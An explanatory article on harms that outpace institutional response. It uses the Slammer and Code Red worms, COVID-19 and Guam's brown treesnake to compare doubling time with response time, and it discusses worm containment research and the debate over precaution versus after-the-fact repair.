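# Harms that spread faster than institutions can respond

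## What it means for harm to spread faster than a response

Some harms, such as a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help), an infectious disease or an introduced predator, spread because existing cases produce new ones. The damage therefore grows for as long as nobody acts, and people need time to notice the problem, agree on what to do and do it. Computer scientists, epidemiologists, ecologists and lawyers have each studied, in their own field, whether people respond soon enough.

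The Slammer worm is a good first example because it spread too fast for even a quick response to contain. It began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites were filtering out its traffic within an hour, which is about as fast as people can respond in the early hours of a weekend. The filters relieved network congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected.

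### The stages of a response

The timeline of any response has five points: the harm starts, someone recognises it, someone with the authority to act decides to do so, the action begins, and the action takes effect.

```
START ---------- DETECTION ---------- DECISION ---------- ACTION ---------- EFFECT
| detection lag  |   decision time    | time until the action takes effect  |
|------------------------------ response time ------------------------------|
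```

Response time has three parts. The detection lag runs from the start of the harm until someone recognises it. Decision time runs from then until someone authorises action. The third part is the time until that action takes effect.

In practice the points are less clear-cut than in the drawing. The time of detection, for example, depends on who is doing the detecting. On the morning of Slammer, Dave Stewart (2003), in *SQL Server Worm?*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, reported at 07:50 UTC that his server had stopped spewing traffic once he rebooted it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre that published warnings about computer security, issued the official alert, *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003), at 17:01 UTC, eleven and a half hours after the worm started. An administrator who read the mailing list that night would have had a much shorter detection lag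 than one who waited for the advisory.

In an epidemic, the delay between an intervention and its effect is easy to forget, and cases can multiply in the meantime. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, examined the United Kingdom after 13 March 2020, when the authorities told people with symptoms to isolate at home. Daily confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. Italy's figures followed a similar course after the government closed schools on 5 March.

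Pellis and colleagues estimated that an infected person took about five days to fall ill, and that a British patient then took about five more to reach hospital, where most testing happened. The case count on a given day therefore reflected infections from well over a week before. Part of the eightfold rise came from people who were already infected when the measure began, so no action taken that day could have prevented it. If the measure was too weak, the people who had ordered it would find out only after nine days of growth, and they would have to wait as long again to judge whatever they tried next.

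*Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates an outbreak that begins with 100 exposed people and a policy that tightens or relaxes restrictions according to the case count. When the count came from rapid public testing and was two days old, cumulative cases were 80 percent lower than when it came from hospital tests and was 14 days old. The average level of restrictions was also 6.7 percent lower. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The more general principle, from control engineering, is that a delay in measurement limits how well any feedback system can perform, however the response is tuned.

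### How spreading harms grow

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. It is easiest to describe by its doubling time, the time the number of affected units takes to double during early growth. Pellis and colleagues estimated that confirmed COVID-19 cases in European countries doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. At that rate, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and about a million in two months.

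People tend to misjudge exponential growth because little seems to happen until the last few doublings, when nearly all of the damage occurs. Ten doublings before a harm reaches everything it can, it has reached only about a thousandth of that, and a reasonable person could take it for a minor problem.

No harm can keep doubling forever, because it can reach only a limited number of units, such as computers, people, habitats or users. These units are its susceptible population. For Slammer, they were the machines that ran certain Microsoft database software without the patch for one known flaw, and the worm infected at least 75,000 of them. For a virus new to humans, the susceptible population is nearly everyone. As the harm uses up its susceptible population, growth slows, which is called saturation. Each copy of a worm like Slammer tries internet addresses at random, so as the infection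 spreads, a growing share of attempts land on machines that are already infected or immune. Plotted over time, the number of infected machines forms an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

Saturation can mislead anyone who judges a response by the growth curve, because the count levels off both when a measure works and when there are no targets left to infect. Someone who knew only that Slammer's growth stopped in the same hour the filters went up might well have credited the filters.

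The number most people remember from the pandemic is the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. When it stays below 1, the spread dies out. If each case causes four others, control has to prevent three of every four transmissions; if each causes two, half is enough. But the reproduction number doesn't measure how fast cases multiply. One early estimate put it at 2.2 for COVID-19, based on a doubling time of 7.4 days. Pellis and colleagues showed that 2.2 also fits an epidemic that doubles in about three and a half days, if people pass the infection on sooner after catching it. Conversely, a single measured growth rate was compatible with reproduction numbers from 2 to 5, depending on the assumed timing of transmission.

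The doubling time is therefore a better guide than the reproduction number to whether a response will come too late, because the number of doublings during the response time determines how much the problem grows before the response arrives. The reproduction number affects how strong the response must then be. Pellis and colleagues argue that fast growth combined with long detection delays explains the trouble countries had in 2020 better than a high reproduction number alone.

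It also follows that a harm is fast only relative to the institution responding to it. Computer worms multiply in minutes, viruses in days, and invasive species over years. If an institution needed a month to reach a decision, the early European COVID-19 epidemic would have doubled ten times in the meantime, a thousandfold increase. For the Slammer worm, a decision would have been pointless after ten minutes. But a month would be an excellent response time for a plant or animal that takes decades to cross an island.

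### Speed and permanence

How fast a harm spreads is a poor guide to how hard it is to undo. Moore and colleagues called Slammer the fastest computer worm in history, but removing it from a machine was trivial. The worm existed only in the computer's memory, so rebooting erased it, and a patch stopped it from coming back. AusCERT, an Australian computer security team, passed on a bulletin that gave this remedy.

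The brown treesnake on Guam is close to the opposite. It arrived there shortly after the Second World War, probably hidden in ship cargo. According to the US Geological Survey's *Brown treesnake (Boiga irregularis) fact sheet for Pacific Island residents and travelers* (2005), the snake was first sighted in the early 1950s, was conspicuous in the centre of the island by the 1960s, and had probably spread over all of it by 1968. That left about twenty years in which to respond. But the snake is nocturnal and secretive and lives in trees, and according to *Biology and impacts of Pacific island invasive species* (2007), there was little public or professional recognition during those two decades of how far it had spread or what it was doing. The snake eliminated 13 of the island's 22 native breeding bird species. Of the twelve native forest bird species, three survive in the wild, according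 to the US agriculture department's page *NWRC Research Areas*, and one of those, the Mariana crow, is on the verge of extinction.

"Cleaning up" covers both dealing with the thing that spreads and restoring what it destroyed. For the first job, specialists distinguish containment, which stops further spread but leaves in place what has already spread, from eradication, which removes every individual or copy from a defined area or system. Even if someone removed every snake from Guam, the lost birds would not come back on their own, and only the species that people took into captive breeding still have a chance of returning. Slammer could be erased with a reboot, but it had already caused airlines to cancel flights and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

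Slammer's easy removal was also partly luck. Infected machines sent out so much traffic that their owners could hardly miss them. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had spread for only ten minutes and then gone quiet, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the machines might never have been found. That one change would have made the worm much harder to remove, which is a reason to be careful about calling any harm reversible before knowing whether all of it can be found.

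### Repair afterwards or precaution beforehand

This bears on the old question in technology policy of whether a society should let a new activity go ahead and repair any harm that appears, or first ask for assurance that the activity is safe.

The best-known recent defence of correcting harms after the fact is *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016). Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, holds that people should be free to experiment by default and that problems, "if any develop, can be addressed later". He argues that societies learn from mistakes, and that rules written against imagined harms prevent improvements that nobody will ever see. When something does go wrong, courts can award damages under the ordinary law of negligence and product defects, and the prospect of paying them makes firms more careful in advance. In his testimony for the congressional hearing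 *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) applies the same view to artificial intelligence, arguing that American states should police harmful uses afterwards under general laws. He lists the power to order product recalls among the existing tools that could apply to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, cites him in arguing that the urge to legislate usually exceeds the justification for it.

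*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) accepts much of this argument. It supports weighing costs against benefits where damage is local and bounded, but not where damage spreads and cannot be reversed. Learning from experience requires surviving it, and if the possible outcome is total ruin, the evidence comes too late to use. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin becomes a near certainty if the risk is taken enough times. In such cases the paper puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, whereas Thierer puts it on whoever wants to restrict it.

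The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Thierer allows for precaution where a threat is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic". Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for ruin on the scale of human extinction or the end of life on the planet, which neither Slammer nor the snake came near. Most spreading harms fall between these cases, and both tests give odd results for them. Thierer's guidance counts a "distant / unclear timeline" as a reason against precaution, but in 1950 the harm from a few snakes near Guam's port was distant and unclear, and by the time it was tangible much of it was permanent. Taleb and colleagues sort harms into local ones and ones that propagate irreversibly, so a worm that went around the world and vanished at a reboot has no obvious place. They also treat ruin as infinitely harmful, which is hard to apply if precautions can cause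 ruin too. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that steps against one catastrophe can create catastrophic risks of their own, and if that is so, both acting and not acting may risk infinite harm.

After-the-fact correction requires a response that arrives while repair is still possible, and Thierer's general case mostly assumes that it will. It usually does when a faulty product injures its buyers one at a time, because the tenth injury prompts a lawsuit or a recall and the remaining buyers are spared. When a harm doubles, the ten-thousandth case comes only about ten doublings after the tenth, which took a month for COVID-19 in early 2020. Thierer's best answer is that courts do not have to be fast, because the fear of having to pay damages prevents harm beforehand. That is a fair point about companies that can be identified and sued, but it applies much less to Slammer's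 author, whom nobody had identified when Moore and colleagues wrote, or to a snake in a ship's cargo.

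## Doubling time against response time

If a harm keeps doubling at a steady pace, its size when a response takes effect depends only on the initial number of cases (N0), the response time and the doubling time.

```
size when the response takes effect = N0 × 2^(response time / doubling time)
```

During the response time, a harm grows by a factor of two raised to the number of doublings that fit into that time. The delay therefore affects the final number of cases far more than the starting number does. Halving the starting number halves the final number, the same reduction as responding one doubling time sooner. Halving the response time reduces thousandfold growth to roughly 32-fold growth. Making the doubling time twice as long has the same effect, so slowing the spread helps as much as speeding up the response by the same factor.

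The formula also gives the time until the harm runs out of targets. Starting from one case, the harm reaches a susceptible population of size S after log2(S) doublings, where log2(S) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give S. This is only a few dozen doublings even for a very large population.

CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found that Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds during its first minute. Its 75,000 known victims are about 16 doublings from a single machine, which would take 2.3 minutes at that pace. Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, infected 359,000 machines, or about 18.5 doublings. In their Slammer study, Moore and colleagues put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, so those doublings would take a little over 11 hours. Code Red's almost fivefold larger victim count accounts for only between two and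 three extra doublings, so nearly all of the difference in timing comes from the doubling time.

Code Red doubles 1.6 times during an hour's delay, which roughly triples the number of infected machines. Slammer had almost run out of machines to infect within ten minutes, so the doubling formula doesn't apply to it over a full hour. The formula would give 423 doublings, and 2^423 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

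### Growth with a limit

The logistic curve, which flattens as targets run out, has this equation in its simplest version:

```
di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

solution:  i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))
```

Here i is the share of the susceptible population already infected, and di/dt is how fast that share is growing. The contact rate, β, is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time when hardly any others are infected. The factor (1 − i) accounts for attempts wasted on machines that already have the worm. T is the time when half the population is infected. Early on, i is tiny, so (1 − i) is close to 1 and the infected share grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 0.693/β (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

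For a worm that picks its targets at random, β can be calculated from how the worm works. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. If N machines are vulnerable, each attempt has a chance of N/2^32 of hitting one, and a machine that makes r attempts a second finds r × N/2^32 victims a second. Moore and colleagues report that each machine infected by Slammer made about 4,000 attempts a second during early growth. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds. The 75,000 is a minimum count, and a larger number of vulnerable machines would shorten the calculated time.

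The next table applies both formulas to Code Red, starting from one machine and doubling every 37 minutes.

| Response takes effect after | Doublings | Machines infected, steady doubling | Machines infected, logistic equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 13.0 | 8,000 | 7,900 |
| 9 hours | 14.6 | 25,000 | 23,000 |
| 10 hours | 16.2 | 76,000 | 63,000 |
| 11 hours | 17.8 | 234,000 | 142,000 |
| 12 hours | 19.5 | 721,000 | 240,000 |

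Delaying the response from the eighth hour to the ninth allows about 15,000 more infections, and delaying it from the eleventh to the twelfth allows almost 100,000. Steady doubling and the logistic equation agree until roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines are infected. After that, steady doubling overestimates the total, and by the twelfth hour it gives twice as many infected machines as there were vulnerable ones. When steady doubling would have reached every vulnerable machine, the logistic equation gives half. Reaching 90 percent takes about three more doubling times.

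### Blocking each case or blocking the worm

These formulas assume that a response stops all spread at a single moment. Real responses differ in what they stop, and this changes how much time institutions have to act. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) compared two ways of containing a worm by running many simulations of each.

Their simulated worm resembled Code Red. It could infect 360,000 machines, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. The researchers counted a defence as fully effective if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours, which they considered a reasonable minimum time for motivated specialists to develop and distribute a cure. They also required the defence to hold in 95 of 100 simulated outbreaks, since one designed for the average outbreak would fail regularly.

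One defence blocks infected machines individually. When the system detects one, it sends that machine's address to everyone else, and they ignore all traffic from it. In the other defence, once the system has identified the worm, everyone filters out any message that contains the worm's code, whoever sent it. For both defences, the simulated reaction time runs from an infection until the block is active everywhere. It includes detection, telling the participants and switching on the block, but no time for anyone to deliberate.

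Blocking cases one by one was fully effective only if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. The general block had two hours.

The 20 minutes follows from the contact rate. For this worm, β is 10 × 360,000/2^32, or 0.00084 victims a second, so an infected machine takes an average of 1/β, or 1,193 seconds (19.9 minutes), to find its next victim. If the defence cuts off each machine sooner than that, the average machine infects fewer than one other, so the reproduction number is below 1 and the outbreak dies out. If the defence takes 40 minutes, each machine infects two others on average before it is blocked, and the worm keeps spreading even though the defence catches every case.

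Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, reached the same threshold by counting attempts instead of minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, one attempt in 11,930 hits a target. They proved that a worm is certain to die out if each infected machine is limited to 11,930 attempts in total, and that it could spread indefinitely if the limit is higher. At ten attempts a second, a machine reaches this limit in 19.9 minutes. Since the proof doesn't depend on speed, it also covers slow worms. A limit of 10,000 attempts would keep the whole outbreak below 360 machines with 99 percent probability.

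Blocking cases one by one works only if the reaction takes less than about 1.44 doubling times (1 divided by 0.693). The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, much faster than the 37 minutes given for Code Red. A worm that doubled every 37 minutes would have left 53 minutes to block each case, and Slammer would have left 12 seconds.

The general block has more time because one detection is enough to stop every copy of the worm. The defence has until the worm reaches the largest acceptable number of victims, which in the simulation was 3,600, or 1 percent of the vulnerable machines. A worm that starts on one machine reaches that number after 11.8 doublings, or about 2.7 hours in an average outbreak. The simulated limit of two hours is lower partly because the defence also had to cope with outbreaks that started unusually fast.

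A two-hour reaction was therefore just about fast enough to contain the worm with a general block, but with case-by-case blocking the worm infected every vulnerable machine within the day. Accepting more damage doesn't allow much more time. CAIDA's summary of reaction times put the limits for keeping the same kind of worm to 10 percent of vulnerable machines at 25 minutes for case-by-case blocking and three hours for the general block. Tolerating ten times as many infections added five minutes to the first limit and an hour to the second.

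Moore and colleagues pointed out that the technology for blocking cases one by one already existed, and that nobody needs to understand the worm to use it. A general block needs a reliable description of the worm, which a person or a system has to produce while the worm is spreading. It also depends on all copies being alike. If a worm rewrites itself so thoroughly that each copy needs its own description, the general block also has to handle cases one by one, and it loses its advantage.

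Either defence can also block legitimate traffic. A mistake in a list of addresses cuts off an innocent machine, whereas a badly chosen general filter can cut off a whole kind of traffic. Moore and colleagues noted in their study of Slammer that the worm was unusually easy to filter because it used a channel that carried little essential communication. If it had used the channel for ordinary web pages, filtering that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

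Faster worms shorten all of these limits in proportion. At 100 attempts a second, ten times the rate of the first simulated worm, Moore and colleagues found that keeping infections to 10 percent required a reaction within 3 minutes for case-by-case blocking and 18 minutes for the general block. The 3-minute limit may even be too long, since each infected machine finds its next victim after two minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even the general block had to work within two minutes. Slammer was faster still, doubling every 8.5 seconds, and at that rate it would have passed 1 percent of its 75,000 victims after about 80 seconds.

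### Incomplete coverage

For all these results, the researchers assumed that every machine on the internet takes part in the defence and learns of the worm at the same moment. They then dropped the assumption of full participation. They started with a map of the internet's 11,582 separately run networks from the day Code Red broke out and added 338,652 machines that the real worm had infected. In one set of simulations, a share of the networks filtered the worm at their own borders. In another, the largest internet providers filtered all traffic passing through them, including traffic between other networks.

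When three-quarters of networks filtered the original worm, using a general block and reacting within two hours, more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines were still infected after a day. When the 40 largest providers did the filtering, the figure stayed below 5 percent. Large providers sit on most of the routes between other people's machines, so the ten largest covered 88 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, while three-quarters of all networks, filtering only their own traffic, covered 75 percent. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of coverage, since 100 well-placed providers did better than more than 5,000 ordinary networks.

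Filtering by the 100 largest providers could not contain a fast worm. These providers covered 98.9 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but a worm making 100 infection attempts a second still infected at least 18 percent of the machines within a day. Reacting in under a second made no difference, because the worm kept spreading along unfiltered paths. The providers could hold infections to 1 percent only if the worm made no more than about 30 attempts a second. When half of the networks filtered at their own borders instead, the limit was 2 attempts a second, which was too low to contain even Code Red.

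The open paths were probably spread unevenly, which may explain how a gap of about 1 percent could let through 18 percent of the damage. If they had been spread evenly, the worm would have made about 1 percent of its normal contacts and doubled roughly every 2.2 hours. Starting from one machine, it would have infected about 1,800 others in a day, or half a percent of the total. When every network in the model filtered at its border, 0.7 percent of the paths between machines remained open, and these would be the paths within each network. A worm that gets into a large network can spread through all of it at full speed because it meets no filter there. If this is the explanation, a small gap in coverage is much more dangerous when it leaves one large group entirely exposed than when it leaves everyone slightly exposed.

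Beyond a certain point, money spent on a faster response is wasted and only wider coverage helps. The growth formula can't show this because it assumes that the response stops all further spread as soon as it begins. When a response stops only part of the spread, growth continues with a longer doubling time.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formulas are least reliable at the start, when there are only a few cases and how soon the next ones appear depends heavily on chance. One machine infected with the simulated worm needs 20 minutes on average to find its first victim, but it could easily take five minutes or forty. Once 1,000 machines are infected, a new victim turns up about every 1.2 seconds, and the random variation averages out. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average after four hours, and no more than 80 percent in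 95 of every 100 outbreaks.

In *Deterministic and Stochastic Models for the Detection of Random Constant Scanning Worms*, Rohloff and Başar simulated a Code Red-like worm several times from a single infected machine. The runs produced nearly the same curve, but shifted in time, sometimes by hours. When the simulations started with half of the vulnerable machines already infected, the runs were practically identical. Chance in the first few infections had caused the shifts. Action achieves most in the early hours, but forecasts of the remaining time are also least reliable then, so a safety margin of a few doubling times is sensible.

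Limits other than a shortage of victims can also slow a harm's spread. The logistic equation predicts that Slammer would reach 90 percent of its targets in less than three minutes. According to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, it behaved like a textbook random worm for about 40 seconds. Growth then slowed because its copies were competing for network connections that had no capacity left to carry more attempts. A forecast from the first minute would have overestimated the worm's spread over the next few, but the slowdown was too small to help anyone.

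Uneven contact is a more common problem. The equation assumes that every infected unit is equally likely to reach every other, which was roughly true of Code Red and Slammer because they chose addresses at random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released a few weeks after Code Red, favoured nearby addresses. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that it made half of its attempts within its own large block of addresses, three-eighths within a much smaller block nearby and only one-eighth across the whole internet. Once past a company's firewall, it could spread very rapidly inside. No single doubling time describes such a worm, since it can be saturating one organisation while it is just arriving in another. An administrator could have learned little from an internet-wide average about how long their own network had left.

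Growth rates also change during an outbreak, sometimes because the response is working. Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to infection attempts recorded at one site. They found that each machine infected with Code Red initially infected 1.8 others an hour in July 2001, but only 0.7 when the same worm became active again on 1 August. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime. More of the worm's attempts therefore failed, and its doubling time rose from about 23 minutes to about an hour, which gave everyone else more time to respond.

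That figure of 23 minutes conflicts with the 37 minutes in the Slammer study. The difference matters because the doubling time is in the exponent. At 37 minutes, an hour's delay triples the number of infected machines, and at 23 minutes it multiplies them by six. *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002) puts the start of the outbreak at about 10:00 UTC, and Staniford and colleagues' fit puts its halfway point shortly before 17:00, almost seven hours later. If the worm started from one machine, it would have taken 7.1 hours to reach that point with a doubling time of 23 minutes, and more than 11 hours with 37 minutes. The shorter figure fits that day better, unless the worm started from a hundred or more machines. Estimates of how many attempts each infected machine made also differ. Moore, Shannon and claffy observed roughly 11 a second, while the Slammer slides give about six. Code Red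 was one of the most closely measured outbreaks of its time, yet a planner who used the longer doubling time would have expected four more hours before half of the vulnerable machines were infected.

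## Code Red and Slammer, worms that spread within hours and minutes

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001 and hardly spread. It chose its targets with a random number generator that started from the same value on every machine, so every copy worked through the same lists of addresses in the same order. A newly infected machine mostly tried machines that earlier copies had already reached. Staniford and colleagues describe the resulting growth as linear, since extra copies did little to speed up the search.

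On 19 July a second version of Code Red began to spread. Moore, Shannon and claffy found that it differed from the first only in giving its random number generator a different starting value on each machine. Copies therefore searched different parts of the internet, and infections grew exponentially. Code Red v2 infected 359,104 machines in about fourteen hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at its peak.

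Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) wrote that the internet had "dodged a bullet". The attack targeted a single numerical address and went ahead only if a server answered there, which made it trivial to disable. The worm also did little to the machines it infected, though it could easily have corrupted their data or reformatted their hard drives. Even so, one estimate put the cost of recovering from Code Red and its successors at more than 2.6 billion dollars.

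Removing the flaw took much longer than the outbreak. Restarting a machine erased the worm, but on 19 July so many infected machines were scanning for others to infect that some were reinfected while their owners installed the patch. According to Moore and colleagues' study of containment, it took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most machines, and thousands still had it after six weeks.

Each day from 24 July, Moore, Shannon and claffy tested a random 10,000 of the infected addresses. The number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percent a day in the last week of July, even though national news programmes were warning that the worm would return on 1 August. After it returned, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 percent.

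The 32 percent is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Staniford and colleagues that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines by 1 August. They inferred this from the worm's slower growth, but growth also slows when machines become unreachable. Some internet providers had temporarily blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which protected machines that still had the flaw and may explain part of the gap.

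Many people who needed the patch probably didn't know it concerned them. Microsoft (2001) had published it on 18 June, a month before the outbreak, and urged "all web server administrators" to install it immediately. Web servers normally run all night, but the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore, Shannon and claffy therefore suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Language probably mattered too, since by 14 August owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain, compared with 13 percent of those in China.

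### Why Slammer was about 250 times faster

Slammer appeared eighteen months later. Like Code Red, it tried addresses at random.

| | Code Red v2 | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the outbreak | 19 July 2001, about 10:00 UTC | 25 January 2003, shortly before 05:30 UTC |
| Infected addresses counted | 359,104 in about 14 hours | 74,856 in 30 minutes |
| Attempts per machine, early on | 6 to 11 a second | about 4,000 a second |
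| New victims per machine, early on | about 1.8 an hour | about 7 a minute |
| Main limit on speed | waiting for replies | network capacity |

Code Red had to open a connection to another machine before it could send itself there. It sent a short request, then waited until it got an answer or a time limit ran out. Each copy made about a hundred attempts in parallel, at a total rate of 11 a second, so each attempt took about nine seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

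Slammer spread without waiting for replies from the machines it targeted. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and a vulnerable machine became infected as soon as it processed that packet. Each copy could therefore send packets to new addresses as fast as its host machine and internet connection allowed. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded one machine making 26,000 attempts a second. The early average was about 4,000 per machine, several hundred times Code Red's rate. But Slammer had fewer vulnerable machines to find, so each attempt was less likely to succeed, and overall it spread about 250 times as fast as Code Red.

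The contact-rate formula put Slammer's doubling time at about 10 seconds, close to the published 8.5, but the agreement may be partly accidental. Moore and colleagues estimated that each infected machine found about seven victims a minute, and they equated this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one machine takes an average of 8.6 seconds (60/7) to find its next victim. The infected population doubles sooner because the new victims start searching too. The logistic equation gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds at the same rate.

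The formula gives a contact rate of 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32, or 0.070 victims a second. That is 4.2 a minute, well below the measured seven. The two rates would match if about 125,000 machines had been vulnerable, which is possible because 75,000 is a minimum count.

Code Red's published doubling time of 37 minutes may also be the time an infected machine took to infect one new victim. That is 1.6 victims an hour, close to the 1.8 that Staniford and colleagues fitted. It implies a doubling time of about 26 minutes, which would remove most of the conflict with their figure of 23 minutes. Both worms would then have doubled in about 30 percent less time than published, but Slammer would still have been roughly 250 times faster.

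Slammer couldn't keep up this pace because it filled the networks it was using. After about three minutes, its copies were together making 55 million attempts a second. If 75,000 machines were infected by then, each was making about 730 attempts a second, less than a fifth of the early average. Infected machines at the same site shared one connection to the internet, and once a few of them had filled it, further infections there didn't add to the total. Some networks also failed under the load. But 55 million attempts a second was enough to try every internet address once every 78 seconds on average, so the worm still finished spreading within minutes.

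### The prediction

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver predicted worms this fast in 2002, the year before Slammer. They simulated an internet with 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that made ten attempts a second, like Code Red, took about five and a half hours to infect half of them. At 100 attempts a second, it infected nearly all of them in under an hour, or in roughly 15 minutes if the attacker prepared carefully. They estimated that the most elaborate design could infect nearly every target in less than thirty seconds. They concluded that people would have no chance to respond to such a worm, but they also called for an international centre for outbreaks of malicious software, modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control.

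The prediction was right about the speed, but Slammer took far less effort to build than the paper's fastest designs would have. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports no sign that the worm's author had prepared a list of targets. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore and colleagues judged the worm's author to be a decent but unremarkable programmer. Much of the code came from a published example of how to exploit the flaw, and the author's additions to the random number generator contained three mistakes.

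The slides estimate that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to do something useful. A substantial response began far too late, whether it took two to three hours, as the slides estimate, or many sites were filtering within one, as the article reports.

Moore and colleagues also concluded that if only about 20,000 machines on the internet ran a program, a worm as fast as Slammer could infect all of them in under an hour. Security specialists had considered such uncommon programs safe from random-scanning worms because a random attempt would so rarely find a machine running one. That rarity had protected the machines only because earlier worms scanned slowly.

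### Counting infections with unused addresses

Researchers tracked both worms by monitoring blocks of unused internet addresses, since they couldn't inspect every infected machine. Nobody has a reason to contact an unused address, so almost all traffic sent there comes from scans, faults or attacks. A worm that picks addresses at random hits a block in proportion to its size. If the block contains one in 256 of all addresses, it receives about one in 256 of the worm's attempts, and researchers can multiply the number they see by 256 to estimate the total.

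For Code Red, the main block was a network of that size at the University of California, San Diego. An infected machine that made 11 attempts a second would hit it about every 23 seconds, so the observers noticed new infections quickly. They lost their best data at 16:30 UTC, around the peak of the outbreak, when a filter on a campus router cut off traffic to the block to relieve congestion caused by the worm. A less complete backup record covered the rest of the day, but nobody knows how long the worm kept infecting 2,000 machines a minute.

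The researchers who tracked Slammer monitored much smaller blocks, which together held about one address in 16,000. That would have been enough to detect a copy that chose freely among all addresses, since at 4,000 attempts a second it would have hit one of the blocks about every four seconds. But the mistakes in the random number generator restricted each copy to a limited set of addresses. Many copies could never have contacted the blocks, and the researchers could not count them. The 74,856 addresses they recorded in the first half hour are therefore a lower bound on the number of infected machines. The trade magazine eWeek reported more than 200,000, which the researchers' count doesn't rule out.

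This bias does not affect the estimate of 55 million attempts a second. Copies of the worm started at different points, so across thousands of them every address was about equally likely to receive an attempt. The blocks therefore received a fair sample of the traffic, even though they missed many of the machines sending it.

Counting addresses can also give a total that is far too high. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected machine can be counted several times. Moore, Shannon and claffy saw two million addresses spreading Code Red between 2 and 16 August, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. They concluded that address counts become unreliable after about a day. This problem affects the Slammer count much less, because it covers only half an hour. Both counts could also be too low, because a whole office can share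 one public address and look like a single machine.

The observers also could not find where Slammer started. The address blocks they monitored were too small to detect the first infected machine, and the code contained nothing that identified its author.

### Damage from a worm that carried no attack

Slammer only copied itself and did not delete files or steal data. But one infected machine could fill its site's internet connection, cutting off every other computer there, including those that had never run the vulnerable software. The worm also sent traffic to so many different addresses that it overwhelmed routers and switches, some of which crashed. According to the slides, many sites lost their connections with only a few infected machines.

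Slammer spread through a flaw in database software, but it also stopped cash machines. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed. eWeek reported that large numbers of cash machines and shop payment terminals in Vancouver stopped working for a couple of hours from eleven on Saturday morning, more than thirteen hours after the worm appeared. Some systems were still down on Monday. Berinato's *Patch and Pray* describes a six-hospital network that Slammer knocked out, which sent its doctors back to paper records. The worm also led to cancelled flights and failed terminals at an emergency call centre.

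The worm could harm these organisations even if they weren't intended targets and had few vulnerable machines, because they depended on networks it could reach. Counting infected computers therefore understates the harm. An organisation that had patched all its own database servers could still suffer if it shared a connection with one that hadn't.

### The patches that people had not installed

Microsoft (2002) published a patch for Slammer's flaw on 24 July 2002, rated it critical and told administrators to install it immediately. Slammer appeared 185 days later. Code Red's victims had 31 days to install a patch, counting from Microsoft's bulletin, or 23 days if the patch came out on 26 June 2001, as Moore, Shannon and claffy report.

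Some of the victims were surely careless, but installing a patch also carried risks. The head of information technology at the six-hospital network told Berinato that his staff received fixes every day and were reluctant to install them, because they thought it safer to wait until Microsoft had tested a batch together. A faulty fix can stop a hospital's database just as a worm can, and in any given week the fix may well have seemed more likely to cause trouble.

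Installing the patch did not guarantee lasting protection either. Microsoft had issued a separate fix that the same database software needed to run normally. If an administrator installed that fix after the security patch and let the installer overwrite certain files, the server could lose its protection, though the administrator would have had good reason to think it was still safe. Microsoft revised its bulletin on 31 January 2003, six days after the worm, to clarify the correct order. GAO's *Information Security* (2003), testimony to Congress from the US government's auditors, found that organisations frequently failed to install patches quickly or correctly.

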